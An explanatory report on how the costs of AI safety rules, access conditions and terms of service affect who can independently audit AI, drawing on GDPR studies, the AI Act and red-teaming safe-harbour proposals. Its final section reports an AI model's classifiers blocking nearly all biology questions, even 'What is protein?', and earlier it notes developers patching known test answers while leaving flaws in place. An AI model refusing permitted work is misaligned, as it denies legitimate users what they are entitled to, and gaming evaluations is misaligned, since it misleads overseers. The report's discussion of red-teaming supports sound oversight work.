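# How the cost of AI safety requirements affects who can oversee AI

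## Who oversees AI and why fixed costs shut small overseers out

In AI oversight, people outside the companies that build artificial intelligence check what AI systems can do, how they behave and whom they affect. Governments do part of this work through regulators and AI safety institutes, which are state testing bodies. Audit firms, universities, charities and defence lawyers do much of the rest. All of them work under rules whose stated purpose is to prevent harm, such as data-protection laws, identity checks on people who want to use a powerful model, and contracts that limit what a tester may publish. Meeting these safety requirements takes money and staff time and carries legal risk. A large organisation can spread this burden over many projects, but a university group with a single grant cannot. Safety requirements can therefore affect who is able to check AI, as well as how safe it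 is.

### The overseers

An overseer here is anyone outside an AI developer who scrutinises AI systems or uses AI to check the conduct of powerful institutions. The costs affect four kinds of small overseer most.

Academic auditors test models as part of university research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a pool of talent that a growing audit profession cannot ignore. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) do similar work outside universities. One of them, METR, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Public defenders, lawyers whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford one, encounter AI when the prosecution relies on software to link a client to a crime.

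Regulators in small states are the fourth kind of overseer. Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents in 2025, and its staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record that Kenya ran a model itself. The paper argues that independence requires more than taking part, because an evaluator must be free to judge and publish, able to run and repeat the tests, and able to keep going over time.

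Scrutinising AI is different from using AI to scrutinise others, though one person may do both. A defender who challenges a face-recognition match is scrutinising AI, and needs to know how the system works and how often it errs. The same defender might use a language model to search hundreds of hours of police video. An ordinary commercial model is adequate for that job if it is affordable and does not refuse to discuss violent crime.

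### What safety requirements demand, and who pays

Safety requirements fall into five kinds, and the bill goes to a different party in each.

Some safety rules require developers to document their models, test them or submit to an audit. For example, an Illinois law of July 2026 requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The developer initially bears the cost, in fees and staff time, and may pass it on to customers.

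Conditions on access are the terms an overseer must accept before using a model, such as identity checks, security standards, query limits, and bans on certain uses. The burden of these conditions falls on the overseer, often as legal risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, terms of service that companies wrote to deter misuse also make honest researchers fear a suspended account or a lawsuit. Overseers also become dependent on a developer when they test on its free credits, which gives them a reason to avoid findings that would lead the developer to withdraw the credits.

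Accreditation is formal recognition by a body with authority that an auditor meets set standards. The auditor pays for training, paperwork and quality systems before earning any fees.

Confidentiality and evidence rules protect trade secrets and determine what a court or an auditor may see. Anyone who needs the information has to spend lawyers' time or wait to get it. Even a public auditor can depend on a supplier. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan, where the unemployment agency relied on outside developers to retrieve data about its own algorithm and failed to give the state auditor complete and timely records.

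Developers build blocks into models to make them refuse requests the developers judge dangerous. These blocks hinder every user somewhat, but they most hinder people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as researchers who have to ask a model an attacker's questions to find out whether it could help one.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an overseer can learn about an AI system depends on how deeply the developer lets them access it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three main levels of access and the tests each allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds an account of the dangers. The table combines the two.

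| Level | What the overseer can reach | Tests it allows | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the overseer's queries | Standard test sets, hand-written attacks | Misuse of the model's abilities |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities | Reverse engineering of the model's size and design |
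| White-box | The weights (the model's numerical parameters) and all inner workings, with the ability to retrain | Automated attacks that exploit the inner workings, study of internal mechanisms, retraining to expose dormant abilities | Theft of the weights, knowledge of how to defeat safeguards |

Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, which means documents, training data and the results of the developer's internal tests.

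Researchers differ on how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum because it works for any type of model and yields direct evidence of behaviour. Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough, since a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. The two positions are compatible. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the minimum, the access of an ordinary user. A regulator who arrives after an accident is usually in the same position. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats such a regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who needs the model holder's cooperation to see more.

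Charnock and colleagues point out two problems with testing a model through ordinary access. The safeguards on a commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave a tester with too few results for a statistically sound conclusion. Even testers given special access have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and in July 2026 some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. A large team can meet a short deadline by assigning more people, which a team of three can't do.

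Developers can give overseers deep access to a model without handing over its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the overseer sends tests through a controlled interface. They say the overseer can run every test that full white-box access permits but cannot copy the parameters. However, someone has to build and supervise the interface, and Charnock and colleagues expect that work to strain the developer's staff.

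### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

A fixed cost is one that an overseer must pay once to take part at all, however much or little work follows. Take an overseer with a budget B, an entry cost F and a cost c for each audit. The number of audits it can run is

(B − F) / c

Without the entry cost F, a budget of B would pay for B / c audits at a price of c each, so the share of work lost to the entry cost is F / B. For a given entry cost, that share depends only on the size of the budget, not on the price of an audit.

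Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the fixed entry cost F is $60,000 and the cost per audit c is $40,000. An overseer with $100,000 could run 2.5 audits without the entry cost but only 1 with it, a loss of 60%. An overseer with $10 million would go from 250 audits to 248.5, a loss of 0.6%. An overseer with $90,000 would have $30,000 left after paying the entry cost, which is not enough to complete one audit.

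If the rule added $10,000 to the cost of every audit instead of charging an entry fee, both the small and the large overseer would lose 20% of their work. The fixed cost is what affects the small overseer more, but overseers can share it. If ten groups with $100,000 each split one entry cost, each would pay $6,000 and lose 6% of its work.

Real audits are expensive for reasons unrelated to safety rules. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of one run of PaperBench, a test in which an AI agent tries to reproduce twenty research papers, at about $9,500. Comparing nine models on nine agent tests cost about $40,000, and running that comparison eight times to get reliable results would cost about $320,000. These costs are mostly for computing and would keep many academics out even if F were zero, so the absence of small overseers is not by itself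 evidence against any safety requirement. To reduce the costs, the article recommends that evaluators publish their full results in a common format so that other groups don't have to pay for the same run again.

The formula leaves out costs that overseers aren't billed for, such as legal liability. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less capital than developers, may face liability out of proportion to their fees and so refuse to audit the riskiest systems. One lawsuit can cost more than a small overseer's whole budget, so even a modest chance of being sued may deter it.

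### Concentrated capability and concentrated scrutiny

Critics of safety requirements often conflate the claim that the rules concentrate AI capability in large developers, because small firms cannot afford to comply, with the claim that they concentrate scrutiny in large overseers, because small auditors cannot afford to take part. Either can be true without the other. For example, a law that binds only the biggest developers does not burden small ones, but it may still send all the audit work to a few large firms if the conditions on auditors are demanding. Research on companies' compliance costs is relevant to the first claim but does not directly show how the rules affect overseers such as universities or public defenders.

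Scrutiny already appears to be concentrated. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies being evaluated. They also note that Anthropic, after promising in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. No rule required Anthropic to choose an established firm, so although its choice shows the market moving toward such firms, it doesn't show that safety requirements caused the move.

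### The case for strict requirements

The argument for high barriers rests on how much harm a single failure can do. Each person with access to a dangerous model adds to the risk of a leak. If each user had a 1% chance of leaking it (another invented figure) and the leaks were independent, ten users would bring a 10% chance of at least one leak and a hundred users a 63% chance. Nobody can recall stolen weights. Honest users can leak a model too, since a thief can break into a laboratory with poor security. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator given a version of the model without refusals could use it to mount a cyberattack. Fake accounts, copied models and accidents during testing have already done damage.

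A certificate from a careless auditor may be worse than none, because customers, insurers and regulators relax when they see it. When companies choose their own auditors, lenient ones attract business, and one lax firm can lower the standards of the rest. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings, and they want an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

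Both arguments are serious, but they support some requirements much better than others. The leak argument is strongest for white-box access and for models the public cannot use, and weak for black-box queries to a product anyone can buy. As for bad audits, two of the world's largest accounting firms audited Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues trace such failures to auditors' reliance on a few big clients, and the Boeing failure to excessive self-certification. That history is a good reason to demand independence and competence, but it gives little support to high entry costs, which tend to exclude the academics and charities with the fewest financial ties to developers.

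Another answer is to give the most sensitive work to the state. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes in high-risk industries and concluded that public bodies should take a direct part in grey-box and white-box evaluations. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that this could require hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union. Few small states could staff such a body.

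### What outsiders contribute

Shutting out small overseers matters more if they add to what developers already publish. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people from model developers and examined 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely the work of third parties. They scored each report and source for detail on seven subjects, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context). Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' reports.

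| Subject | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

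The last column counts a source once for each model it covers, so one source can count many times. The gap in average scores also overstates the difference in diligence between third parties and developers. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper with nothing to report rarely entered the sample, while a developer that reported nothing scored zero. They also recorded whether an evaluation was reported in detail, not whether it was sound. Even so, without outside evaluators, the public would lose most of its detailed evidence on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance.

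The last row of the table shows a case where a requirement could help overseers. Outsiders produced nothing on labour conditions because only developers hold the records. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only if these help sales or "if regulation forces us". A duty on developers to disclose can therefore make an overseer's work cheaper, or make it possible at all. Reuel and colleagues favour such duties, but warn that without support the duties could burden small developers and organisations in poorer countries most. The study did not examine why outsiders stop evaluating, so it measures what would be lost if they stopped, but not whether safety requirements cause them to stop.

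### Four questions for each case

Whether a particular requirement is worth its cost to small overseers depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What does the requirement demand, and from whom? A duty on developers and a condition on auditors may sit in the same law and have opposite effects on oversight.
2. What does it cost, and who pays? The answer has to separate fixed costs from costs per audit, and to count staff time, legal exposure and dependence on the developer along with money.
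3. What danger does it guard against, and on what evidence? A recorded theft or a failed audit weighs more than a scenario, though a rare and irreversible harm can justify action before the first case.
4. Would a cheaper measure protect as well? Candidates include a controlled interface in place of a copy of the model, an entry cost that several overseers share, and a safe harbour, which is a promise or rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspension.

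## European privacy law and the AI Act: do compliance costs favour large firms?

The best measurements of whether protective rules favour large organisations come from economists' studies of websites, apps and firms subject to European privacy law. No AI law has been in force long enough to yield comparable evidence. The European Union (EU) began enforcing its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on 25 May 2018. Organisations that handle the personal data of people in the EU must have a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent. They must also secure the data, keep records of how they use it, and correct or delete it on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger.

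### Websites and their technology vendors

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Many vendors collect data about visitors, so under the GDPR each one can add to a website's legal risk. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined whether websites responded by dropping small vendors and keeping large ones. They scanned the home pages of 27,303 popular sites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each page contacted.

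Their main measure of concentration was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the vendors' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, and four equal firms score 2,500. If every vendor loses the same proportion of its customers, the index stays the same. It therefore shows whether large vendors kept a larger proportion of their customers than small ones did, even in a shrinking market.

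One week after GDPR enforcement began, the average site used about 15% fewer vendors than just before, and the HHI, a measure of market concentration, had risen by 17% for the whole market, from 146 to 171. Among advertising vendors it rose by 25%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6.2%, so the shift favoured those two companies rather than larger vendors in general.

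By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and overall concentration (HHI) had returned to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. This rebound is hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also influenced sites outside the EU, and vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year before enforcement, so the later figures mix the law's effect with the market's own growth. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and some sites may have decided it was safe to add vendors back.

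Websites chose which vendors to keep, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they favoured large vendors because these offered better products or safer compliance. A small vendor could lose customers even if complying cost it nothing, so a fixed compliance cost may not have caused the early rise.

Other studies of concentration disagree with one another. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the vendor market became more concentrated. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies up to 2020 and had very little effect after that. Both findings may be right, because vendors need websites to choose them, while social media companies deal directly with their users.

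### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest effect in this literature. It tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect. New apps averaged about 60,000 a quarter in 2020, compared with roughly 200,000 before the GDPR.

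The apps that left had few users, and their combined market share averaged 3.3%. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. Each generation of apps launched later attracted 45.3% less use relative to the size of the market, a drop almost as large as the fall in the number of new apps. If developers could have predicted which apps would fail, they would have abandoned mainly those, and use would have fallen much less. Using a model of consumer demand, the researchers estimated that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps.

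These estimates also rest on a before-and-after comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but the averages for six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the law's influence reached everywhere. The same pattern would appear if something else had removed the apps. According to a response from the University of Oxford (2022), a likely cause is Google's removal of outdated apps, which followed its announcement in December 2017 that apps would have to support recent versions of Android. More than 116,000 apps vanished in a single day well before enforcement of the GDPR began, and Apple's store had no similar drop.

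The Oxford response seriously weakens the claim about apps that left, but it weakens the claim about new apps less, because the number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store by late 2018. A survey of 650 German developers suggests the law had some effect of its own. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The main figures count apps without sorting developers by size, so they are only indirect evidence that small developers suffered more.

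### Small and large firms compared

Most studies that compare firms by size find a heavier burden on small firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design than the vendor and app studies because it compares EU firms with similar firms in the United States. It uses seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider and finds that EU firms stored 26% less data than the American firms two years after the GDPR. It estimates that the law raised the cost of using data by 22.4% on average and by 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

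These estimates cover only costs that grow with the amount of data a firm holds. They omit one-time expenses, such as setting up a data-protection system, which weigh most on small organisations according to the fixed-cost formula, so the true gap between small and large firms is probably wider. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. If those figures are right, a large company's burden is lighter relative to its size only if it is more than about 41 times as big as the smaller business.

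Smaller websites also lost a larger share of their visits after the GDPR took effect. Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior*, studied 6,387 popular websites, using visits by non-EU users to non-EU sites as the control group. Weekly visits fell by 4.9% after three months and by 10% after 18 months. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.5% and the largest tenth lost 9%, though about a quarter of all sites gained visitors. Johnson and colleagues had rejected this kind of control group because many sites changed their practices for all visitors. If that happened here, the true losses may be larger than the estimates.

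The evidence on profits is less settled. In their working paper *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), Frey and Presidente found that profits fell by 8% among firms exposed to the law and by almost twice as much among small technology firms, while large technology firms were barely affected. In the published version (2024), they put the fall for technology firms at 2.1%. The two figures cover different groups of firms, but the gap between them is a reason to treat the earlier estimate cautiously.

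*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the GDPR's average cost as modest and treats the heavier burden on small firms as the robust finding. The studies support the claim that the burden is heavier for small firms, but how much heavier is much less certain. The evidence that the effect lasts is stronger for web traffic than for vendor concentration.

### Cost estimates for the AI Act

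The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Developers of these systems must document them, test their accuracy, arrange human oversight and run a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for keeping a product up to standard. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

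The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft. In a study for the European Commission, the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated that compliance would add about €29,000, or 17%, to the cost of developing a €170,000 high-risk system. They put the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

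The 17% cost applies to each system, so it is proportionally the same for a firm with one system as for a firm with twenty. The quality management system is a fixed cost for each firm. At the lower estimate of €193,000, a firm with one product would pay more for the quality management system than it spent developing the product, while a firm with twenty products would pay €9,650 per product.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, used the study to argue in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. It also warned that a small business with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000. That figure is roughly the highest cost of setting up a quality management system plus a year's maintenance, so it applies to a firm that has no such system and pays the top price.

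CEPS researchers replied that this reading inflated their results. The 17% was for a firm that did none of the required work already, but many firms test and document their products anyway. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. Their reply is convincing about the cost to Europe as a whole, but less reassuring for a small company whose only product is high-risk, since such a company is also the least likely to have a quality management system. All these figures are forecasts made before the final Act added duties on general-purpose models.

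The EU eased the Act in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. It also extended concessions for small and medium-sized businesses, such as simpler documentation and lower limits on fines, to companies with up to about 750 employees. Large firms benefit from the delay as much as small ones do. The concessions reduce large firms' advantage, but extending them mainly helps mid-sized companies.

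### Size thresholds and California's SB 53

A size threshold deals with the asymmetry more directly, by exempting small organisations from a duty altogether. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of advanced AI, uses two thresholds. Developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish basic information about each new model of this kind and report serious safety incidents. Those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, also exceeds $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

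The computing limit works as a rough test of wealth. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, training on that scale cost about $100 million in 2023. But computing gets cheaper, so a fixed limit gradually covers smaller developers. SB 53's revenue test spares them the heaviest duties, but it does the same for a well-funded company with a very capable model and little revenue.

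Both limits can miss dangerous models. Some recent models get much of their ability from extra computing while they work on an answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and report only the cost of the last step. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported a cost of less than $6 million, which excluded the cost of training the model that DeepSeek-V3 had learned from.

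Casper, Bailey and Schreier recommend counting such hidden costs and applying a rule when a developer passes either a computing limit or a spending limit. SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that meet both of its tests. An either-or rule is harder to evade but covers more small developers, so lawmakers have to decide whether evasion or covering too many small developers is worse. India's data-protection law instead lets the government designate the organisations that must meet the strictest duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this the correct structure but warns that the government might use the power for other purposes.

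### Whether AI will make compliance cheap

AI may reduce compliance costs by doing the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* lists tasks that AI agents could take over, such as testing models, filing reports and tracking changes in the law. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once a tool could do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. In its example, a ban on exporting certain dangerous models would wait until a tool could identify them with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per model. The paper acknowledges that a dangerous ability might emerge before the tool exists, leaving the public unprotected in the meantime.

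Whether automation helps small organisations as much as large ones depends on who can buy the tools and at what price. Suppose a tool cuts the cost of a task from $50,000 to $10,000 for everyone. A firm with a budget of $500,000 would save 8% of it, and a firm with $50 million would save 0.08%. The remaining $10,000 would still take a hundred times as large a share of the small firm's budget. The paper warns that if a few suppliers control the market and charge high prices, the benefits will go mainly to richer firms. It suggests approving tools only when several suppliers qualify, and subsidising small developers.

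The GDPR created a market for compliance tools. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018, and that concentration among those vendors, measured by the HHI, rose from 3,825 to 5,985. Few sites used such vendors, and the classification left out new entrants, so the rise probably overstates how much a few suppliers came to dominate. Still, it shows that demand for compliance tools doesn't guarantee a competitive market for them.

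Some costs would remain however good the tools became. AI cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a legally required waiting period, and some tests of a model need people to attack it by hand. A small firm would also need someone able to spot a tool's mistakes, because the firm would normally have to pay the fine for a wrong report.

### From regulated firms to outside overseers

All this evidence concerns firms that must obey a rule, so it cannot show how such rules affect outside overseers. The most relevant finding for overseers may be how websites chose vendors. If developers likewise favour big-name auditors to limit their legal risk, small auditors could lose work even under rules that cost them little.

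A more concentrated market may also be safer. Large companies can afford security staff, and regulators have fewer firms to watch. In the study by Janßen and colleagues, 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive data, such as location or contacts, left the store within one quarter of the GDPR taking effect, compared with 15.6% of the rest. New apps also became less intrusive, though that trend had begun earlier. However, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how much outside companies tracked users across apps in the UK version of Google's store.

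Concentration also creates risks. Johnson and colleagues found that it rose by 19.3% among vendors likely to handle personal data and by 5.6% among other vendors, so a breach at one of the largest vendors could expose a greater share of personal data. They did not measure breaches or other harms, so their results do not show whether visitors were safer when a website kept Google and dropped a smaller competitor.

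## Academic researchers who risk losing their accounts

University researchers who test AI models risk losing their accounts, because the developer can close them for running the tests. No estimate of compliance costs includes this risk. Most of these researchers use commercial models under the same terms of service as other customers. Those terms include a usage policy, which lists what a customer may not ask a model to produce. A customer who breaks the policy also breaks the contract, and the developer may then close the account or sue.

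### Tests that the terms forbid

Red teamers act as attackers to find a model's flaws before real attackers do. Their work includes asking the model for harmful output, and they often attempt jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Usage policies commonly ban jailbreak attempts, whatever their purpose.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared seven developers' policies as of early 2024. They found that most of the seven had terms that prohibited much of the published research on model flaws. The table shows what each developer offered to researchers and to customers it had penalised.

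| Developer | Researcher access programme | Some explanation of penalties | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |

Several of these companies promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. Most of the promises covered only traditional problems, such as unauthorised access to an account, and Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

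The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers and gives no count. It describes only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper. He found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

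Fear of suspension also led some researchers to choose milder subjects or share their results only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, whose weights they could download and test on their own computers without an account to lose. Longpre and colleagues drew these observations from informal discussions with people who had gone ahead with such research, so the sample leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The paper is good evidence that the deterrent existed, but it can't show how much research it prevented.

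### Researcher access programmes

Developers usually responded with programmes that gave selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes inadequate because the company chose who got in. Applicants without contacts at the company might hear nothing or be rejected without a reason, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that less established researchers worried about their chances of getting a job at the companies they tested.

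Independent review matters most to these researchers. A well-known professor can call someone at the company about an ignored application or a closed account, but a doctoral student at a little-known university usually can't. A reviewer with published criteria, a deadline and no product to protect would judge both cases the same way.

The programmes were still small in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed them. OpenAI offered up to $1,000 in credits and Anthropic offered $1,000, sometimes more. A thousand dollars would pay for about a tenth of one run of PaperBench, the research-replication test. Both companies still applied their standard usage policies, so a researcher could lose an account for using the free credits on a forbidden test. Anthropic had also given one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research,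 the same access as an employee. Deep access for outsiders is therefore feasible, but Anthropic decided whether to grant it.

### The legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to voluntarily offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to penalise their accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing a researcher's account.

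A test under the two promises would go as follows.

1. The researcher checks which systems the developer has opened to testing and stays within them.
2. The researcher runs the test, which may include asking for output that the usage policy bans. The researcher must not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If private data appears anyway, the researcher stops, reports it and deletes all copies.
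3. The researcher promptly reports any flaw and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
4. The developer treats the work as authorised. It waives the terms that would forbid the test and gives up claims under two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. If someone else sues, the developer makes it known that the research was in good faith.
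5. If the developer suspends the account anyway, the researcher can appeal through a transparent process, and the developer restores the account if the research was in good faith.

The company could not be the only judge of good faith. It also could not restrict research for being against its interests, so it could not suspend a researcher for an embarrassing result.

A company can waive only its own claims, so neither promise would protect a researcher from prosecution. In some places, generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Governments would have to deal with that risk. The US Department of Justice did so for traditional security research in 2022, when it announced that prosecutors should not charge people who do it in good faith.

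Researchers had some reason to fear legal action. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. But the newspaper was an opponent in court with its own lawyers, and Longpre and colleagues don't name any academic whom a developer had sued for testing a generative model.

### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also asked the US government for protection. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners requested an exemption for research on whether generative AI produces biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output.

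The Librarian refused the request, and the final rule in the *Federal Register* (2024), the US government's official journal, records the arguments. Opponents called the request premature and so broad that it could cover Blu-ray players. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, supported an exemption. It accepted academics' statements that section 1201 had a "chilling effect" on their work, although it thought the law did not apply to most of what they wanted to do. The Register of Copyrights concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not help.

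IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes a Copyright Office official explaining that the matter "simply is not within the scope of 1201", so the refusal was not a judgement on the research. The Librarian urged Congress to take the matter up. Researchers probably lost little, because developers could still have closed their accounts even if an exemption had removed one legal threat. The next round is under way, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence. The exemptions the Office renews will run from October 2027.

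### Which developers have adopted protections

OpenAI moved first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, but it did not make clear exactly what those terms covered. Cohere allowed stress tests and deliberate attacks on its model if testers disclosed flaws responsibly. It made no explicit legal promise, according to a summary that Longpre and colleagues published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ran bug bounties, which pay people who report security flaws.

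More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking other companies to follow. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer with comprehensive protections. But the brief relies on the 2024 comparison of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what changed after the letter.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a ready-made text for organisations to adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). CyberScoop described it as an attempt to give people who study flaws in AI systems protection similar to the Justice Department's policy for security researchers. An organisation that adopts the statement exempts good-faith research from its own terms and promises not to sue, even if researchers bypass protective measures.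 The statement covers "unintended" outcomes as well as security flaws. It may not protect people who withhold findings until someone pays them, or who copy a model to build a competitor.

HackerOne's text provides most of the legal safe harbour but much less of the technical one, because it contains no appeals process or promise to restore accounts. It also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A shop that runs its chatbot on another company's model, for example, could not authorise tests of that model.

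By late 2026 there was little sign that any leading developer had fully adopted both protections. Some work closely with testers they have chosen. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its varied work with external testers. These arrangements do not protect researchers the developers have not invited.

### Models that refuse safety work

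A safe harbour protects a researcher's account, but it doesn't help if the model refuses the work. Refusals became a larger obstacle in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and send them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, for a time, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the block.

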